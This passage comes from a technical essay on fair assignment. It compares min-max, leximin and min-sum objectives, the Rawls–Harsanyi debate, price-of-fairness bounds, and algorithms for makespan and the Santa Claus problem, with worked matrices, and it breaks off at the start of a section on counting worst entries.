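The vector (9, 1, 2, 1, 4) Pareto-dominates (9, 4, 4, 2, 4) because agents 2, 3 and 4 do better and nobody does worse. Most of the extra dissatisfaction came from the drowning effect, which leximin avoids. Ogryczak describes another case, in choosing sites for public services, where one client lives far from every possible site. Max-min optimises the outcome for that client and leaves the other decisions unoptimised.

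A small part of the complaint still applies, because agent 1 gains 1 and agent 4 loses 2 when we move from the min-sum solution to the tied leximin solution. Most people would probably accept that exchange if agent 1 really is so much worse off.

### A small gain for one and large losses for four

An agent with high costs does little harm under leximin as long as the others can arrange themselves around it. In the next matrix they cannot:

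| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 9 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Agent 2 | 20 | 1 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Agent 3 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Agent 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 8 |
| Agent 5 | 8 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 |

Only two assignments avoid a dissatisfaction of 20. In the first, every agent takes the item with their own number, for a vector of (10, 1, 1, 1, 1) and a total of 14. In the second, each agent takes the next item and agent 5 takes item 1, for a vector of (9, 8, 8, 8, 8) and a total of 41. Min-max and leximin both select the second because its worst value is 9 rather than 10. Since the worst values aren't tied, no tie-breaking rule can change the choice to the first.

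Agent 1 gains 1 and each of the other four loses 7. Any one of these losses is seven times agent 1's gain, so the objection to this does not depend on adding up many small losses until they outweigh one person's large claim, which is what Rawls opposed. In a longer chain of 1,001 agents, a thousand would lose 7 each to spare agent 1 a single unit.

Anyone who accepts Hammond equity has to accept this result. Suppose we change (10, 1, 1, 1, 1) by lowering agent 1's cost to 9.75 and raising agent 2's to 8. Under Hammond equity this is an improvement, because agent 1 is the worse off of the two both before and after. Three more such changes, one for each remaining agent, lead to (9, 8, 8, 8, 8). D'Aspremont and Gevers, who call their equity condition extremist, remark that its full force appears when the worst-off person is in conflict with everyone else. The equity condition is the easiest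 of the assumptions behind the result to give up.

Still, there may be a good reason for leximin's choice that the numbers don't reflect. If a cost of 10 means an injury and a cost of 9 or less means inconvenience, a planner might well inconvenience four people to prevent the injury. The planner's scale would then be wrong, because the step from 9 to 10 should be much larger than the step from 1 to 8.

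Switching to shortfalls also reverses the result. The two vectors become (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 7, 7, 7, 7), and min-max selects the assignment whose total is 14.

### Harsanyi's objection and the replies

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that maximin, another name for max-min, leads to absurd decisions, and that Rawls was wrong to make it the rule for choosing in the original position. It certainly looks absurd as a rule for individual choice, since someone who judged every option by its worst possible outcome would never cross a road to reach a better job. Harsanyi proposed instead that the person in the original position should have an equal chance of being anyone and maximise expected utility, which is the same as maximising total utility when the number of people is fixed.

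The five-agent chain shows how strong the objection is. A person with a one-in-five chance of each place expects a cost of 2.8 under the min-sum assignment and 8.2 under the leximin assignment. Only someone extremely averse to risk would prefer the leximin assignment. Even if we raise every cost to the eighth power before averaging, the min-sum assignment has the lower average, and the preference switches only at the ninth power.

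Rawls (1974) answered in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* by distinguishing maximin as a criterion of equity from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty. He defended the criterion on grounds that do not depend on the rule. On this view, maximin's faults as a way to gamble do not matter, because the planner is not gambling. Agent 1 is certain to get agent 1's outcome, and having had a four-in-five chance of being someone else does not make that outcome any better.

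Rawls later defended the difference principle by appealing to reciprocity. In *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Otsuka (2025) explains that this defence measures everyone's gains relative to an equal division of income and wealth. Measuring gains relative to what people already hold would carry past injustices forward through unequal bargaining power.

The chain also has an equal starting point, because giving the agents items 3, 4, 5, 1 and 2, in that order, results in a cost of 20 for each. Relative to that point, agent 1 gains 10 and the others gain 19 each under the min-sum assignment. Under the leximin assignment, agent 1 gains 11 and the others gain 12 each, which looks much more like a fair division of the benefits. The argument is less useful when no equal assignment exists, as is often the case with indivisible items.

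Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi Dispute*, denies that either side made a technical mistake. Rawls left probabilities out of the original position to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, whereas Harsanyi assumed equal probabilities to model an impersonal point of view. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought in 1973 that Rawls's position did not differ sharply from a utilitarianism that is modest about what people can know.

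Arneson, in *Rawls versus Utilitarianism in the Light of Political Liberalism*, calls the result a standoff, since the argument for maximin is not compelling but the sum of utilities is only one of many functions that morality might require us to maximise. That seems right. Harsanyi makes a strong objection to giving the worst-off absolute priority, but it does not show that they should have no priority. A planner can choose something in between, such as an ordered weighted average, which gives the worst entry extra weight without ignoring the rest.

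### The price of fairness

How much a planner has to sacrifice for the worst-off depends on the problem. *The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) sets out to bound the loss. One motive was practical, since an efficient plan is of little use if the people who have to agree to it refuse. Researchers had shown how to schedule American air traffic to cut the total cost of delays, but most of the proposals were never implemented, apparently because some airlines would have been worse off.

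The price of fairness is the share of the best attainable total that a fair solution gives up:

price of fairness = (best total − total under the fair solution) / best total

Here the totals are of utilities, which cannot be negative. Bertsimas and colleagues consider two fair solutions. One is max-min fairness, by which they mean leximin after dividing each agent's utility by the most that agent could attain. The other is proportional fairness, which maximises the product of the utilities. Their basic bounds assume that:

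- The set of attainable utility vectors is convex, so a weighted average of two attainable vectors is also attainable.
- The set is compact, which means that it is bounded and contains its own boundary.
- Every agent has the same maximum attainable utility, and it is greater than zero.

With n agents, the price of max-min fairness is then at most 1 − 4n/(n + 1)², and the price of proportional fairness is at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n.

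| Number of agents | Max-min fairness | Proportional fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 17.9% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 30.6% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 46.8% |
| 100 | 96.1% | 81.0% |

The max-min bound has a fairly simple proof. If each agent's maximum utility is 1 and φ is the highest level that all agents can reach together, the fair total is at least nφ. Because the set is convex, there are weights adding up to 1 for which the weighted average of the utilities never exceeds φ. Each agent can reach a utility of 1, so no agent's weight exceeds φ.

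If every agent had a utility of 1, the weighted average would be 1, so the agents must give up enough utility to lower it to φ. Since no weight exceeds φ, they must give up at least (1 − φ)/φ in total. The best total is therefore at most n + 1 − 1/φ. Dividing nφ by this bound gives the smallest share of the best total that the fair solution can keep. That share is lowest when φ = 2/(n + 1), where it equals 4n/(n + 1)².

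Bertsimas and colleagues show with a communication network that the loss can be this large. In their five-user case, the network has three links in a row, each with a capacity of 1. Three users need one link each, and two users need all three links. Giving the single-link users everything produces a total of 3. Max-min fairness gives each of the five users a third, for a total of 5/3, so the loss is 4/9 of the maximum total, or 44.4%. The total falls because each unit given to a three-link user takes one unit from each of the three single-link users.

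If the agents' maximum utilities differ, the loss can be larger. The bound then multiplies the term 4n/(n + 1)² by the ratio of the average maximum utility to the largest. For five agents, one with a maximum of 10 and four with a maximum of 1, the bound rises from 44% to 84%. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) replaces this bound with smaller ones that are exact for any set of maximum utilities. It also lowers the bound on proportional fairness for two agents with equal maximums from 8.6% to 6.7%. The loss can be highest when one agent has a large maximum and all the others have very small ones.

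Assuming equal maximums is reasonable when the planner can normalise the utilities, but not when the utilities are amounts of money, minutes of delay or years of healthy life.

### Why the bounds do not carry over to indivisible items

Indivisible items usually violate the convexity assumption. Two attainable vectors may have nothing attainable between them, because nobody can hold half of item 2. Bertsimas and colleagues give an example in which a planner can either give everything to one of two agents, for utilities of 1 and 0, or split the resources and give both a tiny utility ε. Max-min fairness chooses the split, which loses a fraction 1 − 2ε of the maximum total utility. With ε at 0.01, the loss is 98%, far above the 11.1% in the table.

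The loss in the five-agent chain also exceeds the bound. An agent's satisfaction here is 10 minus the cost, or zero if the cost is above 10, divided by the agent's maximum so that every maximum equals 1. The min-sum assignment gives satisfactions of (0, 1, 1, 1, 1), for the highest possible total, 4. Leximin's assignment gives (1, 2/9, 2/9, 2/9, 2/9), for a total of 17/9. Leximin therefore loses 19/36 of the highest total, or about 53%, while the bound for five agents is 44.4%. The bound does apply if the planner may use lotteries and counts expected satisfaction, because lotteries can achieve any weighted average of the assignments' satisfactions.

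Percentages of this kind also depend on where the satisfaction scale starts. In the chain, leximin's assignment has a total cost 27 higher than the min-sum one. For the same two assignments, the loss is 31% if satisfaction is defined as 20 minus the cost, but less than 6% if it is defined as 100 minus the cost. Anyone judging a reported price of fairness should also ask for the loss in the original units.

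For costs that are never negative, a cruder limit does hold for indivisible items. No entry of the leximin vector can exceed the worst entry of the min-sum vector, so the leximin total is at most n times that worst entry. In the chain, the limit is 5 × 10 = 50 and the actual total is 41. A planner who has solved the min-sum problem can quickly calculate the limit before computing a leximin solution.

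### Conditions that favour each objective

Plain min-max suits tasks that run in parallel when only the finishing time matters. When the entries measure people's dissatisfaction, the planner should also break ties between assignments with the same worst case, either by leximin or by the smallest total.

Leximin is easiest to defend against min-sum when the assignment lasts a long time, when nobody can compensate the losers, and when high costs represent serious harm. With few agents and divisible resources, the price-of-fairness bounds limit how much the others can lose. With indivisible items, the planner should compute both solutions and compare what each person gains or loses, as in the two matrices above.

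Min-sum has the better case when the entries are bills that one organisation pays, or when the planner can compare people's gains and losses but not their levels of dissatisfaction. Its case is also strong when the same people rotate through the positions. If the five agents in the chain each spent one week in each position, each would have a total dissatisfaction of 14 under the min-sum assignment and 41 under the leximin one, so all five would prefer min-sum.

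Compensation has a similar effect. If the agents can transfer costs to one another, perhaps through money, they can start from the min-sum assignment and have the other four each take on half a unit of agent 1's cost. The vector becomes (8, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5), which is better for everyone than leximin's (9, 8, 8, 8, 8).

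## Computing a min-max assignment

When each agent receives one item, a short exact method can find a min-max assignment for matrices with thousands of rows. The problem is NP-hard if agents receive several items, and the planner then has to use an approximation or integer programming.

### One item each: the threshold method

When every agent gets one item, the worst entry of any assignment is one of the costs in the matrix. The planner can therefore pick one of these costs, t, delete every agent–item pair that costs more than t, and test whether the remaining pairs contain a perfect matching, which is a set of pairs that includes every agent and every item exactly once. They do exactly when the lowest possible worst entry is t or less, so the answer is the smallest t that passes the test. Burkard and Çela call this a threshold algorithm.

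In the first Golden–Perny matrix, t = 3 fails at once, because agent 1's cheapest item costs 4 and agent 1 has no pair left. At t = 4 these pairs remain:

| Agent | Items costing 4 or less |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 3 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 5 | 2, 5 |

A program might begin by giving item 3 to agent 1 and item 1 to agent 2. Agent 3 can use only those two items, so it has none. The program can fix this by giving item 1 to agent 3 and moving agent 2 to item 2, which is free. A chain of moves like this, which ends at an unused item and adds one agent to the matching, is called an augmenting path. Agents 4 and 5 then take items 4 and 5, and the matching is complete. If some agent has no item and no augmenting path exists, t is too low.

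Binary search keeps the number of tests small. The matrix contains nine different costs. The middle one, 5, passes, so the answer is 5 or less. Then 2 fails, 3 fails and 4 passes, so the answer is 4. A matrix for 1,000 agents can contain a million different costs, but 20 tests are enough. With Hopcroft and Karp's matching algorithm, each test takes O(n^2.5) time, so the whole search takes O(n^2.5 log n). More elaborate versions remove the log n factor.

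The planner can often skip most of the search. Every agent must take an item and every item must go to an agent, so t must be at least the smallest cost in each row and column. In this matrix the largest of those ten minimums is 4, which is also the optimal value of t. Burkard and Çela report that Pferschy compared several methods on problems with up to 2,000 agents. The fastest method computed this bound, found the largest matching at that threshold, and extended it with augmenting paths.

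The threshold method also works for satisfaction, if the planner deletes the pairs worth less than t and looks for the largest t that passes. It works when agents receive several items too, as long as each entry of the dissatisfaction vector describes a single pair. For example, a conference organiser who wants to avoid badly matched reviewers can delete the bad pairs and test whether the rest can satisfy every reviewer's quota. This test is a network flow problem, which is also easy to solve.

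### Checking somebody else's answer

A person who receives a finished assignment can confirm that it is optimal without running the search again, using a theorem that Gross proved in 1959 and that Burkard and Çela present. Take any group of agents and any group of items whose sizes add up to n + 1. The lowest dissatisfaction among pairs between the two groups is a lower bound on the worst dissatisfaction in every assignment. For some choice of groups, this bound equals the smallest worst dissatisfaction that any assignment can achieve.

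The first half follows from counting. If the group has k agents, only k − 1 items are not among the chosen ones, so at least one agent in the group must take a chosen item. That agent's dissatisfaction is at least the minimum over all pairs of an agent in the group and a chosen item.

In the original matrix, the groups are agent 1 alone and all five items, and the smallest entry between them is 4. In the variant where agent 3 may not take item 1, the groups are agents 1 and 3 and items 1, 2, 4 and 5. The smallest permitted entry between them is 5, so no assignment has a worst entry of 4. A planner can also explain to the people affected that agents 1 and 3 both want item 3, and that whoever doesn't get it must bear a dissatisfaction of at least 5.

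### Bundles make the problem NP-hard

The threshold test fails when an agent's entry is the total over a bundle, because items that are each below the threshold can add up to more than it. The problem is then NP-hard even with two identical machines. The proof uses partition, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum.

Given numbers that add up to 2S, we can make each one a job that takes that many hours on either of two machines. The makespan, which is the largest load, is at least S, and it equals S only if the jobs split into two groups of S hours each. A program that always found the smallest makespan would therefore solve the partition problem. So would a program that always maximised the smallest load, because the smallest load can reach S only if both loads equal S.

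Simple rules can miss an equal split even when there are few jobs. For example, if two machines share jobs of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 hours, assigning the longest jobs first, each to the machine with less work so far, gives loads of 7 and 5 hours. Putting both 3-hour jobs on the same machine gives 6 and 6.

With two machines and job lengths that are modest whole numbers, the hardness has little practical effect, because a program can list every load that a group of jobs can produce. The hardness becomes serious as the number of machines grows.

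### The largest load and the smallest load

Minimising the largest load and maximising the smallest look like mirror images of each other. On identical machines they often lead to similar schedules, but when running times differ between machines they can lead to opposite ones. Suppose job A takes 4 hours on machine 1 and 3 on machine 2, while job B takes 1 hour on machine 1 and 5 on machine 2:

| Job A goes to | Job B goes to | Loads of machines 1 and 2 | Largest | Smallest |
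|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | Machine 1 | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 |
| Machine 1 | Machine 2 | (4, 5) | 5 | 4 |
| Machine 2 | Machine 1 | (1, 3) | 3 | 1 |
| Machine 2 | Machine 2 | (0, 8) | 8 | 0 |

Minimising the makespan gives loads of (1, 3). Maximising the smallest load gives (4, 5), with each job on the machine that is slower at it. The second assignment is a very bad way to run a workshop, but it is clearly better if the machines are children and the numbers are the values of two gifts.

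An exact solver can minimise the largest total cost by reversing the signs and maximising the smallest total. This doesn't work for approximation algorithms, because those that maximise the smallest total assume that values are never negative. Replacing each cost c with a positive value such as 100 − c doesn't help either, since each extra chore would then add almost 100 to an agent's total.

Whether makespan or the max-min objective is easier to approximate depends on the agents' valuations. Makespan is much easier for general additive values, but max-min is easier when all agents share one valuation with diminishing returns, so that an item adds less to a bigger bundle. For that case, *Submodular Max-Min Allocation Under Identical Valuations* (Boehmer, 2026) gives an algorithm that guarantees every agent at least two fifths of the best possible minimum, while the corresponding makespan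 problem cannot be approximated within any constant factor.

### Why approximation has limits

An algorithm for makespan has a factor of 2 if its schedule never takes more than twice the optimal time. For the smallest total, a factor of 2 means that the worst-off agent's total is at least half the optimal value. Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos proved that achieving a factor below 3/2 for makespan is NP-hard, and Bezáková and Dani proved the same of factors below 2 for the smallest total. A single construction explains both results.

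Suppose a school has n tutors, n pupils and n rooms, together with a list of workable triples, each made up of one tutor, one pupil and one room. It wants n triples that use everyone and every room exactly once. This is three-dimensional matching, which is NP-complete. It translates into scheduling as follows:

1. Each triple becomes a machine.
2. Each pupil and each room becomes a job of 1 hour, which can run only on machines whose triple includes that pupil or room.
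3. For a tutor who appears in k triples, add k − 1 jobs of 2 hours, which can run only on those k machines.

The total work is exactly 2 hours per machine. If the school's problem has a solution, each chosen triple's machine runs its pupil and its room, the 2-hour jobs fill the other machines, and every load is 2. Conversely, if every load is 2, the 2-hour jobs leave exactly one machine free for each tutor, and that machine must run both the pupil and the room in its triple. The n triples of the free machines then solve the school's problem.

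If the school's problem has no solution, the loads cannot all be 2. Since they are whole numbers with an average of 2, some machine has at least 3 hours and another has at most 1. An algorithm with a factor below 3/2 for makespan would distinguish a makespan of 2 from one of 3 or more, and one with a factor below 2 for the smallest load would distinguish a smallest load of 2 from one of 1 or less, so either algorithm would solve three-dimensional matching.

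The jobs in this construction have fixed lengths, and only the set of permitted machines varies, a special case called restricted assignment. In the general case, which the scheduling literature calls unrelated machines, a job's running time can differ between machines.

### Makespan: solve with fractions, then round

Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos, in *Approximation Algorithms for Scheduling Unrelated Parallel Machines*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the optimum within a factor of 2. It solves a linear program in which jobs can be divided between machines, then assigns each divided job to one machine.

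Let p(i, j) be the time job j takes on machine i, and x(i, j) the fraction of job j that runs there. For a target time T, the linear program looks for fractions, none of them negative, such that:

- the fractions of each job add up to 1;
- the total time on each machine, Σ_j p(i, j) x(i, j), is at most T;
- x(i, j) = 0 whenever p(i, j) is greater than T.

Suppose ten machines share one job that takes 10 hours on any of them. Without the last condition, the program could split the job into ten pieces and give a time of 1 hour. The condition makes every T below 10 infeasible. Binary search finds the smallest feasible T. Every real schedule that finishes by time T satisfies all the conditions, so the smallest feasible T is never above the true optimum.

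The rounding step starts from a "basic" solution to the linear program, which a solver can return. With n jobs and m machines, the first two conditions amount to n + m constraints, so a basic solution has at most n + m nonzero fractions. Every job needs at least one nonzero fraction and a divided job needs at least two, so at most m jobs are divided. The same count applies within every connected group of jobs and machines, so each divided job can go to a machine that already holds a piece of it, with no machine receiving more than one divided job. The undivided jobs on a machine take at most T hours, and the last condition limits the added job to T hours as well. The makespan is therefore at most 2T, which is at most twice the optimum.

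The result can come close to that limit. With ten identical machines, one job of 10 hours and ninety jobs of 1 hour, the optimum is 10 hours. But the linear program may return a solution in which every machine has nine short jobs and a tenth of the long one. Rounding then puts the whole long job on one machine, for a load of 19 hours. Moving that machine's nine short jobs to the other nine machines, one to each, brings the maximum back to 10, so a simple improvement step after the rounding is worthwhile.

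The gap between 3/2 and 2 has hardly narrowed since 1990. *Trusted Advice for Scheduling on Unrelated Machines* (Schieber, Shachnai and Tamir, 2026) lists an improvement to 2 − 1/m, but no fixed factor below 2. Better results are known for restricted assignment. *Santa Claus Schedules Jobs on Unrelated Machines* (Svensson, 2010) showed how to estimate the optimal makespan within a factor slightly above 33/17, or about 1.94, without constructing the schedule. Jansen and Rohwedder later achieved a factor of about 11/6 with an algorithm whose running time grows somewhat faster than any polynomial. If each job can run on at most two machines and takes the same time on both, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of 1.75.

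Most of the difficulty lies in placing the long jobs. When the number of machines is small and fixed, an algorithm can try every placement of the long jobs and leave the short ones to the linear program, which gets as close to the optimum as the planner likes. That search takes too long with many machines, but a planner may already have a good idea of where the long jobs belong. Baba, Bampis and Mitropoulos (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Approximation for Unrelated-Machines Makespan Scheduling*, start from a prediction of these placements. The makespan is within a factor 1 + ε of the optimum if the prediction is accurate, for a small ε of the planner's choosing, and within a factor of 2 however poor the prediction is. Schieber and colleagues prove that knowing only which machines run a long job in some optimal schedule lowers the factor from 2 to √3, or about 1.73.

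These results assume that the information is correct, but it is rarely all correct. Still, someone who draws up a similar schedule every month can sensibly start from last month's placement of the longest jobs.

### The Santa Claus problem

Maximising the smallest total is known as the Santa Claus problem, after a paper by Bansal and Sviridenko (2006) in which Santa tries to make the least happy child as happy as possible. The linear program for makespan works poorly here. If two children want the only gift, and it is worth 100 to each, the linear program can split it and give each child 50, but in an actual assignment one child gets nothing. Deleting child-gift pairs with large values does not help, since one valuable gift may be what satisfies a child.

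Bansal and Sviridenko avoided this by giving weights to whole bundles. For a target T, a configuration for child p is any set C of gifts worth at least T to that child. The configuration linear program has a variable x(p, C) ≥ 0 for each child and configuration, with two kinds of constraint:

Σ_C x(p, C) ≥ 1 for every child p

Σ_p Σ_{C containing i} x(p, C) ≤ 1 for every gift i

Each child receives bundles with a total weight of at least 1, and the bundles containing any given gift have a total weight of at most 1. With two children, one gift and a target of 50, every bundle that meets the target contains the gift. The two children need bundles with a total weight of 2, but the limit for the gift is 1, so the program correctly has no solution.

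The number of configurations grows exponentially with the number of gifts, but an algorithm can find the largest feasible T to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. It works with the dual program, which assigns a price to each gift. If buying every child the cheapest bundle worth T would cost more than all the gifts together, T is infeasible. Finding a child's cheapest bundle is a knapsack problem, which fast algorithms can approximate well.

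Let T* be the largest feasible target. Any actual allocation that gives everybody at least T satisfies the constraints, so the true optimum is never above T* but can be lower. The integrality gap is the largest ratio of T* to the true optimum over all instances.

Six gifts and four children are enough for a ratio of 2:

| Gift | Value | Children who want it |
|---|---|---|
| Doll's house | 2 | 1 and 2 |
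| Train set | 2 | 3 and 4 |
| Book | 1 | 1 and 3 |
| Ball | 1 | 1 and 4 |
| Kite | 1 | 2 and 3 |
| Puzzle | 1 | 2 and 4 |

At T = 2, each child has two minimal configurations, the big gift or both small ones. Put a weight of ½ on each. Every child then has a total weight of 1, and so does every gift, so T = 2 is feasible. (No higher target is, because children 1 and 2 would both need the doll's house in every bundle.)

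In a real allocation, one of children 1 and 2 misses the doll's house, and one of children 3 and 4 misses the train set. To reach 2, each of those two children needs both of the small gifts they want. But any such pair wants one small gift in common, so one of them gets at most 1, which is half of T*.

Restricted assignment also has a smaller linear program that an ordinary solver can handle directly. *Distributed Santa Claus via Global Rounding* (de Vos, Wennmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a version by Davies, Rothvoss and Zhang that separates big gifts from small ones. A child who holds a fraction f of big gifts needs only (1 − f)T from the small gifts and may take at most a fraction 1 − f of each small gift. This program also has a constant integrality gap.

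### Current guarantees for the smallest total

*Integrality Gap of 3.4 for Santa Claus* (Boehmer and Huang, 2026) proves an upper bound of 3.4 on the integrality gap for restricted assignment. This is the best known bound and improves on the 3.534 of Haxell and Szabó. The six-gift example shows that the gap is at least 2, but its exact value is unknown.

Boehmer and Huang's proof does not lead to a polynomial algorithm. It represents each child by several points, one for each minimal bundle worth at least T*/3.4, and links two points if they belong to different children and their bundles share a gift. Picking one point per child, with no two linked, gives an allocation in which every child gets at least T*/3.4. A topological argument shows that such a choice always exists, but it does not provide a fast way to find one.

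The bound is still useful for estimation. If the configuration program gives T* = 34, some allocation gives every child at least 10, and none gives every child more than 34. To find an allocation in polynomial time, the planner has to accept the weaker factor that Cheng and Mao achieved, which can be made as close to 4 as desired. This guarantees every child about 8.5.

The guarantee is far weaker for general additive values, where each child can value each gift differently. Bansal and Sviridenko showed that the integrality gap in this case grows at least in proportion to √n, where n is the number of agents. *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm with a factor of O(√n), which matches this growth. The best earlier result from the same linear program was O(√(n log n)). For 100 agents,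 √n is 10, and the constant in O(√n) could make the guarantee worse.

An older algorithm by Chakrabarty, Chuzhoy and Khanna has a factor of O(m^ε) for any fixed ε > 0, where m is the number of items (some papers call this number n and write n^ε). This factor looks much better in theory, since m^ε is only about 2 with 1,000 items and ε = 0.1. But the running time is m raised to a power proportional to 1/ε, and even if that power were exactly 1/ε = 10, the algorithm would take 10^30 steps.

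| Setting | Makespan: polynomial factor | Makespan: NP-hard below | Smallest total: polynomial factor | Smallest total: NP-hard below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same values for all agents | Any factor above 1 | Exact optimum only | Any factor above 1 | Exact optimum only |
| Restricted assignment | 2 | 3/2 | Just above 4 | 2 |
| General additive values | 2 | 3/2 | O(√n) or O(m^ε) | 2 |

In late 2026, the figures for the smallest total changed slightly, while those for makespan stayed the same. The large batch of proofs that OpenAI released in October seems not to have changed either set of figures. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a catalogue of these results, lists 40 groups in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles refers to makespan on unrelated machines or to the Santa Claus problem. One title mentions scheduling on three identical machines in polynomial time, but it must concern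 a narrower problem, because the partition argument shows that the general one is NP-hard with three machines as well as with two.

For maximising the smallest total with general values, there is a large gap between the hardness bound of 2 and the guarantee of order √n. Nobody knows whether a much better algorithm exists. Either way, the current worst-case guarantee is too weak for a planner with 40 employees and 200 tasks to rely on.

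### Moderate instances: integer programming

What a planner does instead is write the problem as an integer program and give it to a standard solver. For makespan, the program is:

minimise z

subject to Σ_i x(i, j) = 1 for every job j

Σ_j p(i, j) x(i, j) ≤ z for every machine i

x(i, j) = 0 or 1

The same formulation maximises the smallest total if "minimise" becomes "maximise", "≤ z" becomes "≥ z", and values replace running times. Qualifications, quotas and rest periods can be added as further constraints, which is a big practical advantage over the specialised algorithms.

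The solver first solves a linear program that allows fractional values, then picks a variable with a fractional value and tries setting it to 0 and to 1. It abandons a branch once the linear program shows that nothing in it can beat the best solution so far. This takes exponential time in the worst case, but the planner can stop early and still have a guarantee. If the best schedule found takes 42 hours and the solver has ruled out anything below 40, the schedule is within 5% of the optimum. This guarantee is more useful than a general factor of 2 because it applies to the planner's own data. Reporting the lower bound with the result therefore helps readers judge a min-max assignment with bundles.

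Starting the solver with a good schedule, such as a rounded solution of the linear program, makes it faster because it can discard weak branches sooner. Requiring identical machines to be ordered by load also helps, because otherwise the solver may work through the same schedule many times with only the machines' names exchanged.

The formulation matters too. *Fast Makespan Minimization via Short ILPs* (2026) gives a very small program for two unrelated machines. Let x(j) be 1 if job j runs on machine 1 and 0 if it runs on machine 2. A schedule with a makespan of at most C exists exactly when some choice of the x(j) satisfies two constraints:

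Σ_j p(1, j) x(j) ≤ C

Σ_j p(2, j) (1 − x(j)) ≤ C

For the two jobs in the earlier table and C = 3, the solution is x(A) = 0 and x(B) = 1, which gives loads of 1 and 3. The program has at most these two constraints, however many jobs there are.

### When rounding is good enough

If every item is small compared with an agent's total, the planner can skip integer programming. Baba and colleagues explain that rounding the solution of the makespan linear program adds at most one job to each machine's load. If the linear program gives 40 hours and no job takes longer than 30 minutes, the rounded schedule finishes within 40.5 hours, at most 1.25% above the optimum.

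The same holds for the smallest total. *Cycle Cancellation for Submodular Fractional Allocations and Applications* (Chekuri, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard rounding method for additive values, which begins by removing unnecessary divisions of items between agents. Suppose two agents each hold half of item a and half of item b. Agent 1 values a at 4 and b at 2, and agent 2 values both at 3, so each has a total of 3. If agent 1 trades its half of b for another quarter of a, its total stays at 3, agent 2's rises to 3.75, and only a is still divided.

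Each trade of this kind breaks a cycle, here the one from agent 1 through item a to agent 2 and back through item b. Trading around a cycle in one of its two directions leaves no one worse off. Once no cycles remain, the method gives every divided item to one of the agents holding a piece of it, so that each agent loses at most one item's value. If each agent's fractional total is 50 and no item is worth more than 1, everyone ends up with at least 49, which is at least 98% of the best possible minimum. Allocating the items at random in proportion to the fractions is weaker and typically loses a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of agents.

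When items are large, the guarantee can fail to rule out any assignment. In the two-item example, giving item a to agent 1 produces totals of 4 and 3, but giving it to agent 2 leaves agent 1 with nothing. The method's guarantee allows both assignments, since agent 1's loss of 3 is less than the value of item a.

Real problems often have a few large items and many small ones. The planner can then require whole-number decisions only for the large items, let the solver split the small ones, and round those afterwards. With 30 long jobs and 2,000 jobs of under 15 minutes, only the long jobs need whole-number decisions, and rounding the rest adds less than 15 minutes to any machine.

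## Refining a min-max solution to leximin

The methods in the previous section minimise only the worst entry, but leximin also requires the planner to minimise the second-worst entry, then the third-worst, and so on. If each agent receives one item, the planner can do this with one min-sum calculation or a short series of them. Divisible items require a series of linear programs, and bundles of indivisible items require a series of integer programs.

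### Scaling: one min-sum problem with larger costs

Under leximin, no number of improvements further down the sorted vector can make up for a larger entry near the top. A min-sum solver will follow the same rule if the gaps between the costs are wide enough, and Rendl and Burkard based a general method on this. The planner lists the distinct costs in the matrix from smallest to largest, replaces the r-th cost with (n + 1)^r, where n is the number of agents, and solves the ordinary min-sum problem.

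The second Golden–Perny matrix, in which agent 1 dislikes every item, contains nine different costs: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. With five agents the base is 6, so a cost of 1 becomes 6, a cost of 2 becomes 36, and a cost of 10 becomes 6^9, or about 10 million.

| Solution | Sorted vector | Scaled total |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | (9, 4, 2, 1, 1) | 1,680,960 |
| Min-max, as Golden and Perny give it | (9, 4, 4, 4, 2) | 1,683,540 |
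| Min-sum | (10, 2, 2, 1, 1) | 10,077,780 |

This works because, when the scaled total is written in base 6, the digit for 6^r is the number of agents with the r-th cost. No digit can exceed 5, so nothing carries. The smaller of two totals has the smaller digit at the leftmost place where they differ, so its assignment has fewer agents at the highest cost where the number of agents differs. Comparing the sorted cost vectors from the highest cost down gives the same ranking.

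Cubing the costs of the first Golden–Perny matrix was a milder version of this trick, and happened to widen the gaps enough for that matrix.

The drawback is that the scaled costs can become very large. A matrix for 100 agents can contain 10,000 different costs, making the largest scaled cost about 20,000 digits long. Standard floating-point arithmetic is exact only for whole numbers up to about 9 × 10^15, so with 20 agents it can handle only about a dozen different costs. Beyond that, the small entries are lost to rounding, and the solver may return a min-max solution that is not leximin.

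A program can store longer numbers exactly, and Rendl and Burkard's method then takes polynomial time whenever the min-sum problem does. But Ogryczak, Pióro and Tomaszewski (2004) warn in *Telecommunications Network Design and Max-Min Optimization Problem* that such large differences between coefficients can cause serious computational problems, and they consider the approach less useful at large scale. The approach is quite practical for coarse ratings. If 100 agents rate every item from 1 to 5, no scaled total exceeds about 10^12.

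Scaling also requires every entry to be a single cost from the matrix. If a driver works several shifts, adding up the scaled shift costs is not the same as scaling the driver's total, and scaling the total makes the objective non-linear. If the items are divisible, there can be infinitely many dissatisfaction vectors, and Bouveret and Lemaitre point out that in general no single number can then represent the leximin ranking.

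### Counting the worst entries

The planner can make the same comparison without large numbers by treating one cost at a time. The first step minimises the number of agents at the worst value, and each later step does the same for the next value down. Every step is a min-sum problem in which all costs are 0 or 1. In the second Golden–Perny matrix it goes as follows:

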